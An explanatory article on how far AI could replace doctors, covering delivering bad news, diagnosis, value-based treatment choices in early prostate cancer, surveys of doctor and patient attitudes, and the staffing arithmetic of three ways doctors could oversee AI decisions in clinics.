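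AI can already write messages that deliver bad news, and may write them well. Topol cites a review of 15 studies, 13 of which found chatbots' messages more empathetic than clinicians'. But the studies compared text, and many of the raters weren't the patients involved. Schwamm wants to look people in the eye when he tells them they have six months to live, and most patients would probably want that too. They may not want every result delivered in person, though. In a 2023 survey of more than 8,000 people who had looked up their test results online, about 96% wanted to see results immediately, even before a clinician had reviewed them.

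AI has done very well on published diagnostic puzzles full of rare diseases, so unusual cases are a weaker reason to expect work to remain for doctors than they seem. According to Hindustan Times' *Will AI diagnose your next disease?*, Wachter's book classes diagnosis as risky and hard to automate. Diagnosis is risky, but the test results make the claim that it is hard to automate look dated.

The case for keeping doctors involved is stronger when the important clue isn't in the record. In Advisory Board's *AI and physicians*, Jolene Ackerson, a former physician assistant, recalls several patients in a neurological intensive care unit who seemed wrong to her even though their scans and scores hadn't changed. Each time, she was right to act. She doesn't mention how often this feeling was a false alarm. If she had noticed a slightly slower response or a change in a patient's face, a camera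 might eventually detect it too. AI does worse in these cases because it lacks information, and hospitals can give it more.

Taking responsibility doesn't fit any of the three reasons well, because the company that sells the AI can pay damages. Wachter told Smith that a hospital might accept the lawsuits if AI were as safe as a doctor and far cheaper. For now, the payment system also requires a person, because insurers have no category for care without a clinician, as epocrates notes. These rules keep doctors employed whether or not the doctors improve the decision. Emanuel told Southwick that people forgive a death caused by a person more easily than one caused by a machine, which is a more lasting reason to keep doctors.

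### Two men with the same cancer

Weighing a patient's values is probably the strongest candidate for work that should stay with doctors. In an article that NDTV republished, Andrew Parsons, a doctor at the University of Virginia who studies management reasoning, gives the example of two 68-year-old men, Marcus and Tomás, who each have a slow-growing tumor confined to the prostate. Each can choose surgery or radiation now, or monitoring with regular tests and biopsies, followed by treatment if the tumor grows.

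Marcus is otherwise healthy and can't bear to leave a cancer untreated, so he chooses treatment. Tomás has advanced heart failure, which is more likely to kill him than the tumor is. He also watched a friend come out of radiation much weaker. His doctor, who has treated him for years, recommends monitoring, and he is relieved.

The best figures for this choice come from ProtecT, a British trial. About 82,000 men had a screening test, though Parsons describes the trial as following that many men with early prostate cancer. The trial randomly assigned 1,643 men to monitoring, surgery or radiation. After 15 years, about 3% had died of prostate cancer, with little difference between the groups. The cancer had spread in 9.4% of the men assigned to monitoring and 4.7% of those assigned to surgery. But 12 years after assignment, about 24% of the surgery group used pads for leaking urine, compared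 with 11% of the monitoring group. For every 100 men assigned to surgery instead of monitoring, about five fewer had their cancer spread and about 13 more needed pads.

Those are predictions, and an AI could supply them and adjust them for Tomás without anyone having to know him personally. Suppose that only one in five men with heart failure like his would live long enough to benefit. Surgery would then prevent about one case of spread per 100 such men instead of five, while the leakage could start immediately.

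No trial can measure how bad a spreading cancer would be for Marcus compared with years of leaking urine. If those were the only two considerations, surgery would make sense for a man who thought spread was more than about 2.8 times as bad (13 ÷ 4.7). Most men probably would think so. But they would also have to weigh the sexual problems that surgery often causes, the burden of repeated biopsies, and how they feel about living with an untreated cancer. These judgments depend on values, so two well-informed men can reasonably disagree.

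Marcus's fear looks like a value, but it also includes a prediction that he will stay this anxious if he waits. In ProtecT, men in the monitoring group were on average no more anxious or depressed than men in the other groups. Marcus may be an exception, but a good doctor would tell him about this finding before he risked incontinence to escape a fear that might fade.

Parsons argues that AI doesn't know what a patient has been through or which risks he would accept. Many doctors don't know either. Only 43% of American adults have a long-term relationship with a primary care clinician, according to *Resuscitating Primary Care* (2026). Doctors also misjudge what patients want. Mulley, Trimble and Elwyn (2012) cite research in which doctors thought 71% of breast cancer patients considered keeping the breast a top priority, when only 7% of the patients did.

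An AI could spend an hour asking Marcus what matters to him, describe a typical day with incontinence and a week of waiting for a biopsy result, and ask again a few days later to see whether his answers had changed. Decision aids, which are leaflets, videos or websites that explain the options and prompt patients to consider what matters to them, already do a simpler version of this. A 2024 Cochrane review of 209 studies found that they help patients make choices that fit their values.

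Wachter is more doubtful. He gave Smith the example of an Alzheimer's drug that may slow the disease by three months, costs $50,000 and has a 2% chance of causing a brain bleed. He said a computer has no way to take in the patient's values, though AMIE's performance in conversation suggests it could at least ask about them. His worry that a hospital could adjust its AI to favor the treatment that earns it more is harder to answer. Surgeons have financial incentives too, but one change to the software, even just to which side effect it describes first, could influence thousands of patients at once.

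AI may be able to find out what patients value, perhaps better than a rushed doctor can. Doctors would still be useful for noticing when a patient is only repeating what his family wants, and for patients who would rather talk over their decisions with someone they know.

### What doctors use and what patients want

Most doctors already use AI, mainly as an assistant. Southwick reports that 81% of doctors in a March 2026 AMA survey said they used it at work, about twice the share in 2023. They used it for tasks such as documenting conversations, finding research and preparing patients to leave the hospital. EY cites a lower AMA figure of 72%, which may reflect a different question. Neither figure measures how many doctors supervise AI that makes decisions.

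The evidence on patients is older and less clear. The ACP's paper cites a survey in which nearly 60% of Americans had doubts about AI in their care. Psychiatric Times reports that they were uncomfortable with a doctor relying on it, while epocrates reports that they worried about their relationships with clinicians. Both descriptions resemble findings from a December 2022 Pew Research Center survey, in which 60% expressed that discomfort and 57% expressed that worry. ChatGPT had been public for about two weeks at the time, so few of these people could have used a chatbot for medical advice.

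People may also object to the idea of AI more than to its advice. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) showed people identical medical advice, labeled as coming from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor using AI. People rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic when they were told AI was involved.

Surveys like Pew's also leave out price. In an interview with Tradeoffs, Wachter described a choice between a psychiatrist at $300 an hour and a chatbot at $20 a month. Many people who say they want a doctor might choose the chatbot because it is what they can afford, especially if they can't get an appointment, even though they would still rather see a doctor.

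### Three ways to organize a doctor's work

Suppose a group of clinics makes 10,000 routine treatment decisions a month, and each takes a doctor 15 minutes without AI. That is 2,500 hours of work, so if each doctor has 125 hours a month for it, the clinics need 20 doctors. The table compares three jobs that doctors could do if an AI made the decisions instead. The times are guesses, but they show how much the number of doctors needed depends on which job they are given.

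| | Approving each decision | Handling referred cases | Auditing results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases a doctor sees each month | 10,000 | 1,000 | 400 |
| Time per case | 3 minutes | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Doctors needed | 4 | 2 | About 1, plus data analysts |
| Knowledge needed | Broad clinical knowledge and the AI's usual mistakes | Deep knowledge of difficult cases | Clinical knowledge and statistics |
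| Most likely failure | Doctors approve without thinking | The AI doesn't refer a case it gets wrong | Patients suffer harm before anyone sees a pattern |

Doctors can approve each decision with fairly little change to current practice. Mass General Brigham in Boston already has an app, Care Connect, that lists possible diagnoses using patients' records and their answers to its questions, according to a news report quoted by Angry Bear in *Bot docs and the economics of primary care* (2025). The health system launched it because of a shortage of primary care doctors. In KFF's *AI* (2026), Wachter discusses whether future doctors will be "clinician curators" instead of diagnosticians.

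He also thinks people are very bad at watching a machine they have learned to trust. Each of the four doctors will read 2,500 decisions a month, with three minutes for each. If the AI is right 97% of the time, about 75 of those decisions will be wrong. Clear evidence would make the errors easier to spot, and AMA policy now calls for standards on how AI tools cite and explain their evidence. But the job would still be tedious, and it might be hard to persuade good doctors to do it.

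Handling referred cases would be more interesting. Wachter told Smith that he expects radiology to work roughly this way in about ten years, with AI reading every scan first and radiologists checking perhaps 10%. The job would need experts, because nearly every case would be difficult or strange. But radiologists who rarely see a normal scan may lose their sense of what normal looks like, and residents would have few easy cases to learn from. And if the 1,000 referred cases included only half of the 300 errors, the other 150 would take effect without a doctor seeing them.

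Auditors would look for patterns across patients, such as a rise in side effects after a software update. Software can do much of this monitoring without the lapses that boredom causes in people. But someone has to decide which harms matter and when to stop the system, and patients may not want the company that built the AI to make those decisions alone. Hospitals have few people for this work. Wachter told Tradeoffs that until recently perhaps 10 or 20 of UCSF's roughly 30,000 staff analyzed its data, compared with about 20 of 500 at the Atlanta Braves, the baseball team where his son works.

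Even a well-staffed audit can miss a serious problem if it samples cases at random. Suppose an update raises the AI's error rate for one blood thinner from 3% to 20%, and that this drug accounts for 200 of the 10,000 decisions. The AI will make about 40 errors a month with this drug. A random sample of 400 decisions will include only about eight involving the drug, and there's a one-in-six chance that all eight will be correct. Auditors should therefore sample risky drugs much more heavily, and check what happened to the patients as well as whether the decisions looked right.

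A clinic could also combine referrals with audits. This would take about three doctors, only one fewer than approving everything, but they would have 15 minutes for each case instead of three.

Wachter predicts that AI will replace no doctors in the next five to ten years. He once expected radiologists to be out of work before cars could drive themselves, but he now rides in a driverless car about once a week, and UCSF can't hire radiologists fast enough. Even if three or four doctors could do the work of 20, clinics with long waiting lists could keep all 20 busy by treating people who now go without care. If insurers paid only for the same number of patients at a lower price, most of those doctors would have to find other work.
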